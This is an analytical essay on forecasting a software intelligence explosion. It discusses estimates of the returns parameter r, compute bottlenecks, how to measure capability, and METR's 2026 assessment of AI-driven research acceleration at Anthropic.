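The first two rows can describe the same models. In Gundlach and colleagues' sequence of models with an unchanged design, the 63% comes from using LSTMs as the reference and the zero from using dense transformers. If research effort grew by 50% a year, r would be 1.2 with the LSTM reference and 0 with the transformer reference. A forecaster using LSTMs would therefore predict an explosion even though the software had not improved.

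With faster growth in research effort, r stays below 1 in both rows, but the error can still change the forecast. Suppose software seems to improve 3× a year, and a factor of 1.63 comes from using an old idea at larger scale. Removing that factor leaves 3/1.63, or 1.84× a year, and r falls from 1.3 to 0.7. If software seems to improve 10× a year, the same correction leaves r at 2.1. The two corrections that Ho discusses have opposite effects on r, and the result depends on the size of each.

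Published estimates are close enough to the threshold of 1 for this to matter. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1.

### If training compute stops growing

A software intelligence explosion is by definition a period in which compute grows slowly or not at all. Past software progress took place while compute was growing quickly, and much of the measured gain depended on that growth. Ho concludes that existing models probably overstate what research can achieve without larger training runs. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if software would have improved half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should be halved, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

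Forethought's doubling times of 7 months with compute growing and 13 months with compute fixed suggest multiplying r by about 7/13, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.65 and one of 1.89 to about 1.02. Even the 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic for the future, because developers can't repeat the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of past improvements and experiments on a small version of GPT-2. Together, three improvements that help at every scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the total historical gain came from improvements that need large amounts of compute. That share seems to come from comparing the multipliers directly. If the total gain were 350×, for example, a 3.5× improvement would be 1%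 of it on an ordinary scale but 21% on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant one for r.

Davidson replied that researchers might be able to predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, and noted that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers now train models at the largest scale. Josephson answered that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced processors, far more compute than a few years ago. A company whose compute stopped growing could continue to run experiments of that size but couldn't move on to larger ones, and running larger experiments is how developers found out that some earlier ideas worked.

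Forethought also describes a reason to expect faster progress at fixed compute. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so the present scale could offer many that researchers haven't had time to find. An explosion that began after developers reached 10³² FLOP might draw on methods that don't work at 10²⁷. If so, the historical rate is weak evidence of how many improvements remain at the new scale.

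This second argument is more a reason to widen the range of plausible values for r than to raise the estimate. Someone who thought r was well below 1 should now consider an explosion more likely, because more of the range lies above 1, while someone who thought r was well above 1 should consider it less likely. The improvements available at a fixed scale could also run out, so an initial acceleration might not last.

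Forecasts depend heavily on whether they tie software progress to time or to compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that software efficiency improves 5.4× whenever physical training compute grows tenfold. If compute grows 10,000× over a decade, software efficiency therefore improves 835×, which the paper rounds to 1,000×. If software efficiency instead improved 3× every year regardless of compute, the gain over the decade would be about 59,000×. Taken literally, the paper's rule implies no software progress once compute stops growing.

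Forethought draws two conclusions for policy. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, the compute limit would work better on its own than its designers expected, and restricting research would be less necessary. A plan to keep increasing compute while slowing algorithmic research would also be harder to carry out, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice.

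### When a rough number is good enough

Many errors in the single number don't affect r. If every estimate of software efficiency is ten times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct. An error distorts r only if it changes over time, for example by growing with training compute.

Even a permanent slowdown needn't prevent acceleration. Forethought argues that data will become harder to improve once AI systems surpass the human experts who now supply much of it. Suppose this makes every step take 50% longer. Steps that would have taken 12, 10 and 8 months now take 18, 15 and 12, but each is still shorter than the last. This defence works if every step is slowed by the same proportion, but not if each improvement in data is harder to achieve than the last by a growing margin, because that would lower r.

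For some forecasts, other uncertainties are much larger than the error in the software multiplier. In Davidson's simple calculation without AI automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a 3× error in the multiplier would change the forecast by about one year. But Davidson thinks the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all could be anything from one to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take 2 to 16 years at the same rate.

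A rough number is therefore enough to show that an explosion is possible, or to estimate when AI will reach some distant level if compute keeps growing. It is much less useful for deciding whether r is above or below 1 when estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

### What forecasters could use instead

Publishing the whole CEG function would let forecasters look up the gain at the scale they care about and see whether it was still rising at the largest scale tested. However, each extra point on the curve requires new training runs and separate tuning, and the most informative points are the most expensive. The companies that can afford them also have a reason to keep the results private, since competitors could use the curve to see which methods are worth copying.

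A cheaper option is to report how much software has improved at one fixed amount of compute. This matches the explosion scenario most closely, provided that the amount is near what developers would use at the time. Measurements at 10¹⁸ FLOP cost little but may miss most of the benefit of a method designed for 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters also need to compare against recent methods, or the gain from replacing LSTMs will dominate the result.

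Keeping training, inference and data separate would show which kind of progress a forecast relies on. Forethought treats the amount of data, its quality and the range of skills it covers as different potential bottlenecks. A single software figure doesn't distinguish a better learning algorithm from a collection of expert demonstrations, although only the demonstrations need more experts. Davidson's model doesn't include data as a separate input, so it can't represent a data shortage.

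As in economics, separating the inputs means that forecasters have to estimate how easily one can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this for research labour and the compute used for experiments. If their elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how much even an unlimited number of AI researchers can achieve. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant AI labour can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion looks possible. Tadepalli reports that existing estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so forecasts that separate the inputs depend on an important number that nobody knows well.

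The remaining option is to measure capability directly. Ho and colleagues designed their combined benchmark scale without assuming how capability grows with compute, so it can cover models whose training compute is secret. But a capability score doesn't show what caused an improvement or how much compute it would take to achieve the same improvement another way.

A capability scale must also have equal intervals before anyone can say that progress has doubled in speed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index built with this method, to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the spacing of its scores. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If each point in the second year represents half as much real progress as a point in the first, the company progressed at the same speed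 in both years.

Different measures can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change in the pace of progress around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The main published measurement was of capability, not effective compute. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR used AECI, an internal version of the Epoch index. AECI combines Epoch's method with additional results from Anthropic's own benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

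Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

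METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access, which included data on training compute, pre-training and reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR calculated changes in effective compute.

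Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, converts the result back into effective compute. Let s be the earlier growth rate of software efficiency and c that of training compute, both in logarithms. If software alone doubles the rate of overall progress, software must now improve x times as fast as before, where

x·s + c = 2(s + c)

so x = 2 + c/s. Cotra estimates that x is about 2.5 to 3.

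This conversion depends on the disputed rate of software progress. With training compute growing 5× a year, x is 2.7 if software was improving 10× a year and 3.5 if it was improving 3×. Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for research, so AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by about x², which is about 7 in the first case and 12 in the second. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 when the acceleration begins, rising to perhaps 10 as further improvements become harder to find.

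The index also doesn't show what is causing the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

In a comment written after METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from large-scale reasoning training about a year later. This would explain a faster trend without any feedback from AI research, but it doesn't account for the evidence METR saw and couldn't publish.

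Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but points out that they then had more ideas to test, which would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to increase their computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts labour and this research compute as separate inputs, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that limit research compute.
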